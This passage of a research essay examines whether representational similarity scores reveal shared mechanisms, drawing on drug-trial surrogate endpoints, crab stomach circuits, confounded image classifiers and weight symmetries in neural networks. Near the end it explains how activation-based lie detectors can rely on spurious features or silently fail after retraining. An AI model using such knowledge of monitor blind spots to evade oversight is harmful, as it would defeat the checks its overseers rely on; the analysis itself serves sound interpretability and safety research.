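| Marker | Extra heartbeats | Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | Similarity score |
| Treatment | Encainide or flecainide | Penalty that reached the reasoning | Change in training |
| Outcome | Death | All shortcuts taken | Shared function |

By this analogy, meeting the medical standard for a similarity score would require trial-level evidence. Researchers would change how they train a network in many separate ways and measure how each change affects both the score and the function. They would then check whether the effect on the score predicts the effect on the function within a defined class of changes.

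The closest parallel to CAST is training a model to raise its similarity score. The analogy is weaker when researchers only measure a finished model, because they are then using the score as a doctor uses a diagnostic test. A correlation across models is the right kind of evidence for that use, provided that the new model resembles the ones already studied. CAST doesn't count against it, because extra heartbeats did identify patients at higher risk, and the harm came from giving patients drugs to suppress them.

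When a model is trained to raise its similarity score, the record of surrogate endpoints in medicine may even be too encouraging. A drug's side effects depend on its chemistry, but training adjusts millions or billions of weights in whatever direction improves the score. If the score can easily be raised without the model acquiring the function, training is likely to raise it that way.

AI researchers have a large advantage over doctors because they can train the same network twice from the same starting weights, with and without a change, and compare the results. That comes close to seeing one patient both with and without the drug, which Liu and colleagues cannot do. AI researchers can also test each version on as many inputs as they like, including unusual ones, at no risk to anyone.

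Their disadvantage is in measuring the outcome. Deaths are unambiguous and easy to count, and errors on new inputs are almost as easy. It is much harder to establish that two systems share a mechanism, or that a model is honest on questions where nobody knows the right answer. Without a separate measurement of the outcome, researchers can't check Prentice's criteria or estimate trial-level surrogacy. They can get one for mechanism by starting with systems whose internal workings they already know.

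## A crab's stomach rhythm produced by many different circuits

The pyloric circuit, a group of nerve cells that helps crabs and lobsters filter food through the stomach, comes close to being such a system. In crabs it has 13 cells, and biologists know how they connect. They can also dissect the circuit out of the animal, and it keeps producing its rhythm in a dish of salt water.

The rhythm has three steps. A pacemaker group, which includes two pyloric dilator (PD) cells, fires a burst of impulses that inhibits the other cells. When the burst ends, the others recover and fire on the rebound, first the lateral pyloric (LP) cell and then the pyloric (PY) cells. Then the pacemaker fires again. In lobsters one cycle takes about 1.5 seconds.

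Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) note in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* that a few timing statistics are enough to describe the normal rhythm. These statistics include the cycle length, the length of each burst, and the phase of each cell, which is its delay after the start of the PD burst divided by the cycle length. If the LP cell starts firing 0.8 seconds into a 1.5-second cycle, its phase is 0.53.

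These numbers are an activity statistic, but they also nearly describe the circuit's behaviour, because the cells' bursts drive the stomach muscles. Two versions of the circuit with the same timing therefore share a function, in the weakest sense, almost by definition. This makes the circuit a clean test of whether such versions also share a mechanism or behave alike in new conditions.

### Twenty million model circuits

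Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely a circuit's properties must be set for it to produce the rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model cells, one each for the pacemaker group, the LP cell and the PY cells, with seven inhibitory connections between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell, which differed in their ion channels (pores like the sodium channels in heart muscle). Each connection could take one of several strengths, from 0 (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to all but fix the receiving cell's voltage. Four of the connections had five possible strengths, and the three onto the PY cell had six. The number of combinations was

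(5 × 5 × 6) × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. A model passed if each of its 15 timing measures fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average. For example, its cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds, and its LP cell had to start firing between 43% and 64% of the way through the cycle.

| Requirement | Models that met it | Share of all models |
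|---|---|---|
| Cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 timing measures in the lobster range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 measures also within 10% of one chosen model | 207 to 633, depending on the model chosen | 0.001% to 0.003% |

The models that passed on all 15 measures had very different cells and connections. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven connections appeared at every strength tested, including zero. Prinz and colleagues show two models with almost identical voltage traces whose plotted channel and connection strengths all differ at least threefold. Even in the small groups that matched one chosen model to within 10%, most connections covered the full range of strengths.

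The 2026 paper *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* also describes a set of model circuits with the same order of events and similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

Almost 98% of the models failed the 15 measures, so the measures are a demanding test of whether a circuit produces a lobster's rhythm, with a low rate of false matches. The false-match rate is very high when the same measures are used to identify the mechanism, because someone trying to work out the connection strengths in a particular lobster would still have more than 450,000 candidate models.

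The match did narrow down some internal details. The connection from the LP cell to the PY cell was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the passing models, and it is weak in real animals too. Fast, medium and slow rhythms also needed different pacemakers. According to the title of a 2025 paper on a version of the three-cell model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. A normal rhythm should therefore reveal more about the cells' own channels than about the connections between them.

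These simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm, but real lobsters may use only a few of them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. Measurements from animals have since partly settled this question. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that any given property of the circuit differs two- to sixfold between animals. That is much less than the 33-fold range in the models (3 to 100 nanosiemens), but still a lot for circuits that produce the same rhythm.

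One could also object that all these circuits share a single mechanism and differ only in its settings. In every model, a pacemaker drives the cycle and the other cells fire between its bursts. But Prinz and colleagues built that wiring into the models, so the timing measures can't have established that the circuits share a mechanism. The settings matter if they change what the circuit does in other conditions.

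### Circuits that fail in different ways

Temperature is a good test because it affects every channel and connection in the circuit, but not all equally. For *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues kept 32 crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks, then dissected out the circuits and warmed them in steps from 7°C to as high as 31°C.

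Up to 23°C the circuits behaved very similarly. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, but the phases hardly changed, and the three groups of crabs differed only slightly. Above 23°C many of the rhythms broke down, or "crashed", at different temperatures. One circuit lost almost all its rhythm at 27°C, while a few others kept a strong rhythm even at 31°C. The crashes also took different forms. In some circuits the LP cell went quiet while the others kept bursting, and in others the PD and LP cells went quiet while the PY cells fired continuously.

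Heat damage doesn't explain this, because the rhythm returned when the circuits cooled. When Tang and colleagues heated one circuit to 31°C a second time, it crashed in almost the same way as before, which suggests that how it crashed reflects something lasting about the circuit. They argue that circuits with similar internal properties would have crashed in similar ways.

This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had not measured those properties in each crab. The link can be tested in models, whose properties are known. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (Rinberg, Taylor and Marder, 2013) modelled the pacemaker cells and found that models with very similar behaviour at 11°C behaved very differently at high temperatures. The model could crash in two ways, and its exact settings at 11°C determined which.

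A crab's past can also change how its circuit responds to heat without affecting its normal rhythm. The crabs that Tang and colleagues had kept in warm water held their rhythm better at high temperatures. The effect was larger in wild crabs. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* reports that after the unusually warm winter of 2011–12, circuits with a normal rhythm at low temperatures crashed only at 36–37°C. Marder reports that circuits recorded in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C. She calls such differences "cryptic changes" because all the animals look normal at 11°C.

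Changing the acidity produces a similar pattern. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested 15 circuits, all with a normal rhythm at pH 7.8. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a roughly 500-fold range in acidity. At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 circuits fell silent. At the alkaline extreme, pH 10.4, some kept a strong rhythm and others became slow and weak. Circuits with slower PD bursts at pH 7.8 also tended to be slower at extreme pH, so the normal rhythm gave some indication of how a circuit would respond.

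Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) changed temperature and pH together in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*. They found no significant differences in phase between circuits in normal, acidic and alkaline solutions from 11 to 25°C. At 23°C, however, the full rhythm was faltering in two of the eight circuits in acid and two of the six in alkali, but in none of the 15 in normal solution. By 35°C, they had ended the test early for seven of the eight circuits in acid and four of the 15 in normal solution.

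Counting the impulses in each burst would have revealed part of this earlier. At 11 and 15°C, the LP cell fired fewer impulses per burst in alkaline solution, although its phase was normal. But acid caused no such drop at those temperatures, so the count would have missed the weakness of the acid group.

The most direct evidence comes from blocking a single electric current in the circuit. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* reports that the effect varied substantially from crab to crab. The paper attributes this to differences in the combinations of currents that produce the rhythm, with some circuits probably relying more on the blocked current than others.

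The timing statistics also often can't describe a crashed rhythm, because it has no regular cycle to measure. To compare normal and disrupted activity in recordings from 426 crabs, Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues had to use other measures, such as the intervals between impulses.

### Recording only part of a circuit

The pyloric circuit is small enough for researchers to record all its main types of cell, but in most brain areas they can record only a tiny fraction of the cells. They often train an artificial network to reproduce those recordings and then study the network to learn how the brain area works. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this approach on simulated circuits whose mechanisms they had chosen.

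The main example is a circuit that keeps a running total of an input signal, a simple form of short-term memory. A single cell can't do this because its activity fades too quickly, over a time τ. A circuit can hold a signal for longer in two ways.

In a line attractor, one pattern of activity across the cells excites itself and so offsets the fading. If the strength of this feedback is λ, the pattern fades over a time of

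τ / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, a pattern's activity lasts 100 times as long as the activity of a single cell, and with λ = 1 it never fades. In a feedforward chain, no pattern excites itself, so λ = 0 for all of them. Each pattern sets off the next, and a chain of D patterns can hold a signal for roughly D × τ. If connection changes leave the strengths slightly wrong, they cause large errors in a line attractor but do much less harm to a chain.

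Qian and colleagues simulated a circuit of each kind, recorded 5% of its cells, and fitted a model with five internal variables to the recordings. Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity very well. In both models, the longest-lasting pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next longest. Earlier researchers had treated a ratio above 2 as the sign of a line attractor, so by that standard both circuits were line attractors. But the chain is not one, because none of its patterns lasts longer than τ by itself.

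The fitted model makes this mistake because it is too small to contain a long chain. If τ is 10 milliseconds and the real chain has 500 steps, the real chain can hold a signal for about 5 seconds, while a chain of five steps could hold it for only about 0.05 seconds. The small model can therefore reproduce the long memory only through feedback, with λ at about 0.998.

Qian and colleagues also prove a version of this result. They consider a recording of a fixed number of neighbouring cells at one end of a very long chain. One of the recorded cells receives its input from an unrecorded cell, and the best-fitting model replaces that input with imaginary feedback from the recorded cell onto itself. As the chain gets longer, the strength of this feedback approaches 1, and the model approaches a perfect line attractor.

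#### How many cells are enough?

How many cells a researcher needs to record depends on the circuit's mechanism. In the simplest case Qian and colleagues studied, recording every cell for long enough recovers the true connections. Recording 5% of the cells can be enough to identify a line attractor, but it can be badly misleading if the circuit is a chain. A researcher who doesn't yet know the mechanism therefore can't tell whether the sample is large enough.

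More realistic networks and other fitting methods had the same problem. With 5% or 10% of the cells recorded, four common methods all produced models with the wrong long-term behaviour, including steady rhythms that the true circuit did not have. Adding units to stand in for the unrecorded cells did not solve the problem.

Knowing some of the wiring may help more than recording extra cells. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain whose true connections were known. A model given no wiring information largely missed the connections between two groups of cells and relied on false feedback within one group. When researchers pushed it into an extreme state, it oscillated in a way the true circuit did not. Another model received a list of the connections between the two groups, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of strengths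 and followed the true circuit closely in the same test.

Even a model that recovers the unrecorded activity may have the wrong mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) found that a model trained on the current and voltage of a single simulated nerve cell can recover the cell's hidden variables without having the right rules for how they change. Qian and colleagues see directly changing the activity of real cells as the obvious way to confirm a proposed mechanism.

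### How far the match extends

When two pyloric circuits have matching timing statistics, they produce the same rhythm under normal conditions. We can't infer much about their connection strengths from this match, or predict how either circuit will respond to severe stress. But we can predict some behavior under new conditions, such as that a crab's circuit with a normal rhythm at 11°C will very probably keep the same phases at 20°C, whatever its connection strengths.

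The likely reason is that crabs evolved to function at both temperatures. The species lives in water between about 3 and 24°C, and its circuits begin to fail just above that range. Marder notes that random searches for model settings rarely find any that tolerate temperature changes, so crabs must have inherited unusual combinations that do. A model circuit chosen only for its normal rhythm might therefore fail at a temperature that nearly every crab tolerates.

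The same caution applies when researchers compare an artificial network with a brain. Some artificial networks can change internally without changing their output, as a later section explains. A match on ordinary inputs is better evidence of a match on unusual ones if the network was trained or tested under similarly unusual conditions.

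## Image classifiers that match in activity but rely on different features

AI researchers can largely choose which feature a network will use, whereas biologists can't choose how a crab's circuit works. The researchers put a useful feature into the network's training pictures, then remove it to check that the network depends on it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* to make networks that classify pictures by different features, then tested whether RSA could tell the networks apart.

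### A pixel that predicts the category

They began with a case simple enough to work out by hand. Each object is a point whose two coordinates stand for two of its features. One system measures how similar two objects are by the straight-line distance between their points. The other uses the angle between the lines from the origin to each point. Birds and bicycles form clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units apart and the angle between them is 76°, so both systems separate birds from bicycles and their tables of similarities correlate strongly.

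Dogs and aeroplanes form clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero. The system that uses distance still separates the categories but the one that uses angles doesn't, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call a high score between different systems a "mimic effect", and a change in the score when the inputs change a "modulation effect".

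They then produced both effects in real networks. They trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships. From the network's activity, they calculated a typical distance between each of the 45 pairs of categories. They then used a search program to find ten pixel positions, one per category, so that the distances between positions correlated above 0.90 with the distances between categories. They changed one pixel in every photograph, at the position assigned to its category, and trained another copy of VGG-16 on the altered photographs.

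The pixel predicts the category perfectly, so the second network learned to rely on it. The network's activity also depends on the pixel's position, so pictures produce similar patterns when their pixels are in nearby positions and different patterns when the positions are far apart. The researchers had spaced the pixels to copy the first network's distances between categories, which made the two networks' RDMs similar. The paper calls the pixel a second-order confound because it reproduces the pattern of distances between categories as well as varying with the category, which is all an ordinary confound has to do.

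The two networks used different features, since the first was equally accurate with and without the pixel, while the second was perfect with it and close to chance without it. Yet their RSA score was low only on pictures without the pixel. On pictures with it, the score was near the noise ceiling and about as high as the score between two ordinary networks.

Both networks had been trained earlier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the second might have kept some ordinary features. To check, the researchers trained more networks with the pixels in positions unrelated to the first network's distances, or with the pattern reversed. These networks also classified perfectly by the pixel, but their RSA scores were much lower. Leftover ordinary features would have raised the score in all of them.

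### Matching monkey and human visual cortex

The next experiments replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual system that responds to objects. For the monkey data, a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels marked the category, because a single pixel was too hard to learn from the smaller set of pictures. The networks that learned from patches started from random weights, so they had no earlier training on natural photographs.

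| Target system | Pictures | What determined the position of the pixel or patch | RSA score when the pixel or patch was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10 categories | The network's own RDM | Near the noise ceiling |
| Monkey cortex | 8 categories | The monkeys' RDM | Matched an ordinary network's score (p = 0.384 for a difference) |
| Human cortex | 6 categories | How the categories group together | Matched an ordinary network's score (p = 0.647 for a difference) |

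The p-values come from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. They mean the experiments found no reliable difference, which is weaker than showing the scores were equal. When the researchers compared all 3,200 monkey pictures individually instead of averaging by category, the network that relied on the patch scored higher than the ordinary one.

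The comparison with human brains is the most worrying, because the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to how the categories group together, rather than by copying the brain's RDM. They put animate and inanimate things in separate parts of the picture, and faces close to each other. Random positions gave a significantly lower score. Many real features probably follow the same grouping. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane, in colour and texture as well as in shape. Grujičić's worry that a system tracking texture could match one tracking shape is therefore realistic.

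The brain experiments have a weakness that the comparison between networks doesn't share, which is that the brain and the network responded to slightly different pictures. The brain recordings came from earlier studies, in which the monkeys and people saw the pictures without any added pixels or patches. The results show that a network using the wrong feature can reach the usual score, but they don't test this directly on identical inputs.

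Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments show that such mistakes are possible. To show that they are probable, the researchers would need to know how often such confounds occur in the pictures used in actual studies, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown this. Two other studies offer some evidence on this. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that a good part of the scores on one set of Brain-Score data came from the backgrounds of the pictures. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam had earlier found that the correlation between networks and the human visual cortex depends on which pictures researchers use.

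### The same digits from differently organised units

Two networks can also receive the same pictures, do the same task and still divide the work differently among their units. In the workshop paper *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this difference in small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In an ordinary network, many units respond to several digits in varying degrees. For half the networks, the researchers added a term to the training objective that pushed units responding most to the same digit towards similar responses. These units became specialised, while accuracy stayed near 98.5%.

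To measure the change, they treated each unit as a point and placed units with similar responses close together. The Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance measures how closely the distances within one such cloud of points can be made to match those within another. They turned it into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − GW / GW_max

where GW_max is the distance to a cloud whose points have all collapsed into one. In the table below, the similarity scores compare each group with ordinary networks, and each group contains 20 networks.

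| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of internal organisation (GW) | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

RSA and CKA barely change because they ignore which unit does what. Suppose a network's two units respond to a 3 with (1, 0) and to an 8 with (0, 1), so each unit responds to only one digit. In another network, the responses are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so the second unit responds equally to both digits. The distance between the two patterns is 1.41 in both networks, so the RDMs are identical.

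The difference in behaviour is small. The figures for blurred digits are averages over three levels of strong blur, and the difference is not significant at any single level of blur. With mild blur, the networks with specialist units were slightly more accurate (0.873 against 0.870). The added training term also sharpened the units' responses and altered their connections, so any of these changes could have caused the lower accuracy under strong blur. The experiment is good evidence that RSA and CKA can miss a large reorganisation of a network's units, but only weak evidence that such a reorganisation changes what the network does on new inputs.

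The scores were somewhat sensitive to the added term. When the researchers made it five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936. Bertram and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody designed these statistics to show that two networks share a circuit.

### Simple features that dominate the score

A similarity score can also miss a feature that clearly does affect behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature is the value of one entry, A. The hard feature is whether the sum of four other entries is odd:

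easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The networks learned both features and output them almost perfectly on new lists, so both matter equally to the task. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in activity in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

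A simplified calculation shows what this does to RSA. Suppose the easy feature accounts for ten times as much variation as the hard one, and leave out everything else in the activity. On a suitable scale, the squared distance between two inputs is

D² = 10 (if the easy feature differs) + 1 (if the hard feature differs)

Over many inputs in which the two features vary independently, these squared distances correlate with those of a network that computes only the easy feature at

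10 / √(10² + 1²) = 0.995

The correlation with a network that computes only the hard feature is 1/√101, or 0.10. CKA gives the same two figures. A network that does both tasks therefore looks almost identical to one that can do only the easy task.

Real networks showed the same pattern. In RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks that computed hard features even looked more similar to networks that computed only easy features than to networks trained on exactly the same tasks as themselves.

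Although the hard feature accounted for only a small share of the network's activity, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every input by shifting the activity in the direction associated with it. This shift left the answer about the easy feature unchanged, and it was smaller than the shift needed to reverse that answer.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features earlier, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. Networks can also compute hard features in more ways than easy ones. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different activity in the intermediate units, so two networks may give the same answers and still match poorly.

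Simple features don't always dominate, so we can't correct for this by assuming that they do. In one set of experiments with pictures, shape accounted for more of the activity in a ResNet, a common type of network, than colour did, although colour was easier to learn. In the small networks, the hard feature also had a slight advantage under some training settings.

These results also make the noise ceiling harder to interpret. Researchers who estimate it usually treat whatever individuals don't share as noise, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of it may be an important feature that each individual represents differently. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing that feature. For example, the networks trained on several hard tasks matched each other less well than they matched a network trained on several easy tasks, even though that network could not do the hard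 ones.

The similarity is still real, because both networks compute the easy feature. A high score can be good evidence that two systems share something, but it is poor evidence that they share everything that matters to their behaviour.

### What better statistics and better pictures can fix

Defenders of RSA reply that critics often overlook a decade of improvements. A reviewer of *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* made this complaint about that paper, listing better distance measures and methods for generalising across stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these methods and tested them on simulated data with a known correct model.

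One improvement deals with measurement noise. Noise makes even identical patterns look different, so ordinary distances are too large on average. A cross-validated distance uses two separate recordings of each pattern:

d² = (xᵢ − xⱼ)₁ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)₂

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two recordings and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the noise in the two recordings is independent, its contribution averages to zero. When two true patterns are identical, the estimates scatter evenly around zero.

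Another improvement estimates how much a score would change with new people and new pictures. The researcher repeats the analysis many times on random resamples of the people, of the pictures and of both together, and records the variance of the scores (V) in each case. Resampling both together counts the measurement noise three times, so Schütt and colleagues correct the estimate:

V = 2(V_people + V_pictures) − V_both

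Their simulations confirm that the corrected method supports conclusions about new people and new pictures of the kind sampled. This partly addresses the modulation effect. A researcher who samples from a collection of birds, bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes should find that the score varies with the selection, and will report more uncertainty. If the collection contains only birds and bicycles, resampling it cannot show how the score would change with other kinds of pictures.

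These statistical methods don't solve the problem shown by the pixel experiment. If every picture contains the pixel, every resample will contain it too, and Dujmović and colleagues make the same point about cross-validation. Removing measurement noise also does little to solve the problem in the experiments with digits or with easy and hard features, because researchers can read a network's activity exactly.

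Better test pictures can completely solve the problem raised by the pixel experiment, provided that someone suspects the pixel. Removing it was enough to make the score drop. Another test would put the ship pixel on a picture of a dog, so that the pixel indicates a ship and the rest of the picture indicates a dog. The brain-imaging study of hairdryers and guns separated appearance from purpose in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues support this use of RSA, in which an RDM represents a clearly stated hypothesis.

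Using test inputs that all have the same value for the easy feature can also help RSA detect the hard feature. The easy feature then no longer affects the distances, and in the simplified calculation the correlation with the hard-only network rises from 0.10 to 1. Real networks would match less well if they computed the hard feature by different methods. No choice of test inputs would let RSA with Euclidean distance detect a pure rotation like the one in the two-unit example.

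Photographs contain too many features for researchers to separate them all. Researchers can instead search for pictures on which two systems should respond differently, without first identifying the feature responsible. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used specially designed images to reveal differences between models and monkey brains that high scores on natural images had hidden.

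Another option is to use a statistic that focuses on the task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes comparing, image by image, the decisions that can be read from each system's activity. This should reduce the influence of features unrelated to the task. The comparison wouldn't reveal reliance on the pixel if every picture contained it, because both networks would make the same decisions.

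### Unintended features in alignment

If no test input separates the intended feature from an unintended one, a model that uses the unintended feature can be just as likely to match. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, suppose each model has a 0.9 chance of matching whether or not it shares the function. The probability that a matching model shares the function is then 0.2, the same as before the test.

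Suppose researchers compare a model with a reference system that is known to track whether statements are true, but the model actually tracks whether people believe them. The researchers represent each system by a single unit that responds with +1 or −1, and test both on 1,000 statements, half of them true. If people are right about every statement, CKA is 1. If people are wrong about 10 of the true statements and 10 of the false ones, CKA falls only to 0.92, which could easily be mistaken for a good match.

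Testing only the 20 statements that people get wrong would be worse, because CKA would return to 1 even though the model's responses would be the exact reverse of the reference system's. Reversing every response leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged. The test needs both statements that people get right and statements that they get wrong. If people are right about half of the true statements and half of the false ones, CKA falls to 0.

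In a real model, a statement's truth might also account for much less of the activity than its topic or wording. The score could then stay high even on a balanced test, as it did for the networks that computed an easy and a hard feature. Researchers could reduce this problem by using statements that differ in truth but are otherwise as similar as possible.

A related problem affects classifiers that researchers train on a model's activity, for example to detect lies. When Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on a network's activity to predict a label that both the easy and the hard feature predicted well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A lie detector trained this way could learn an easier feature that usually accompanies lying, and researchers could not discover the mistake from its training examples unless some contained lying without that feature or the feature without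 lying.

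## Networks that keep their output while their activity is rearranged

Crabs with different circuits can produce the same stomach rhythm, and artificial networks with different weights can produce the same outputs. In a simple enough network, researchers can write down every set of weights that does the task. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, did this for networks with two layers of weights. They found that two networks can perform the same function with different activity, or different functions with the same activity.

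### How the two come apart

The networks they analysed are linear, which means that each unit passes on a plain weighted sum. One table of weights, W₁, turns the input x into hidden activity h. A second table, W₂, called the readout, turns the hidden activity into the output:

h = W₁x

output = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Take any matrix Q whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activity changes from h to Qh, but the output is

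W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

This is the original output, and it stays the same for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tested.

For example, suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix I, which copies its input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the hidden patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). These lie at right angles, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0. Now choose

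Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], so that Q⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The hidden patterns become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.71. The new readout subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's, which restores the original outputs.

RSA needs at least three inputs, so we add (1, 1) as the third. The three distances between hidden patterns are 1.41, 1 and 1 in the original network and 1, 1.41 and 1 in the altered one. The two sets of distances correlate at −0.5, although the networks compute the same function. Linear predictivity would be perfect, because each unit in one network is a weighted sum of the units in the other.

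Keeping W₁ = I and swapping the two rows of W₂ separates activity from function in the other direction. The hidden activity is identical for every input, so any score that compares the hidden layers will be perfect. But the network now outputs (0, 1) where it used to output (1, 0), and vice versa. If the two outputs stand for "true" and "false", it labels every true statement false. Better test inputs can't reveal this change in the hidden layer, so a researcher has to look at the readout or the outputs.

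### Four classes of solution

A network with more hidden units than it needs has further freedom to rearrange its activity without changing its output, because its hidden layer can carry information that the readout ignores or cancels out. Braun and colleagues start with all the weights that give the lowest possible error on the training data, then pick out three narrower classes, each defined by what the network minimizes.

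| Class | What it keeps as small as possible | Unique similarity matrix? | Kind of noise it withstands best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solutions | Nothing | No | None in particular |
| Least-squares solutions | The overall map W₂W₁ | No | Noise in the inputs |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Hidden activity on the training inputs, plus W₂ | Yes | Noise in the weights |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | W₁ plus W₂ | Yes | Noise in the inputs, and also in the weights if the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable |

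The similarity matrix is closely related to the RDM, but its entries are dot products between hidden patterns instead of distances. Braun and colleagues call the hidden activity task-agnostic in the first two classes, where the matrix can take almost any form, and task-specific in the last two, where the training data determine it completely. The hidden patterns in those last two classes can still rotate, because rotation doesn't change their dot products.

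In the minimum representation-norm class, the matrix depends only on the network's outputs, and multiplying it by itself gives the similarity matrix of the outputs. In the minimum weight-norm class, the matrix also depends on which inputs resemble each other.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy, for instance that a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. In a minimum representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden patterns. They also found other weights with which the network does the task equally well, but its hidden activity forms a picture of an elephant when the table of values is printed as an image.

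They then simulated how this freedom affects similarity scores by repeatedly changing a network's weights while keeping it within its class. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but networks from different task-specific classes matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function.

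Linear predictivity also depended more on the class of solution than on whether the networks shared a function. This simulation probably makes linear predictivity look worse than it is in practice. A linear fit from 16 hidden units can match almost any responses to only four inputs, and Braun and colleagues did not test the fit on held-out inputs.

In the same simulations, a linear readout fitted to the hidden activity at the start soon became inaccurate, even though the network's own output hadn't changed. A lie detector trained on a model's activity could fail in the same way if later training rearranged that activity, and tests of the model's behaviour would not reveal the failure.

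### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Most networks in use are nonlinear, so Braun and colleagues repeated the demonstration on one that classifies handwritten digits. It had 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. After ordinary training, images of the same digit produced similar patterns of hidden activity. The researchers then used a search procedure to adjust the weights until the activity of the 1,024 units on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. They required the network to keep its predicted label for every image in the training set.

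This requirement is weaker than the one in the linear case because it doesn't cover the exact outputs or the labels of new images. In a stricter test, Braun and colleagues used only changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. They could still produce a similarity matrix that didn't reflect the task.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. One method is to add units whose effects on the output cancel, then scale up their activity until they dominate the similarity matrix. For ReLU networks and P sufficiently varied inputs, it is enough to have

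P(P − 1)/2 − 1

hidden units beyond the minimum that the function requires. The RSA score against any target can then come as close as one likes to 1 or to −1, without a change in any output. For 92 photographs, that is 4,185 extra units. The target could be a set of brain recordings, and the network could be computing something entirely unrelated.

These networks were constructed, and training may never produce anything like them. But Theiss and colleagues also trained very small networks to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six solutions with two hidden units each, in two families whose similarity matrices were almost uncorrelated. The families agree on the four training inputs but compute different functions for inputs between those four. The mismatch in activity revealed a difference in behaviour that was not visible on the training inputs.

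### Why noise in the weights matters

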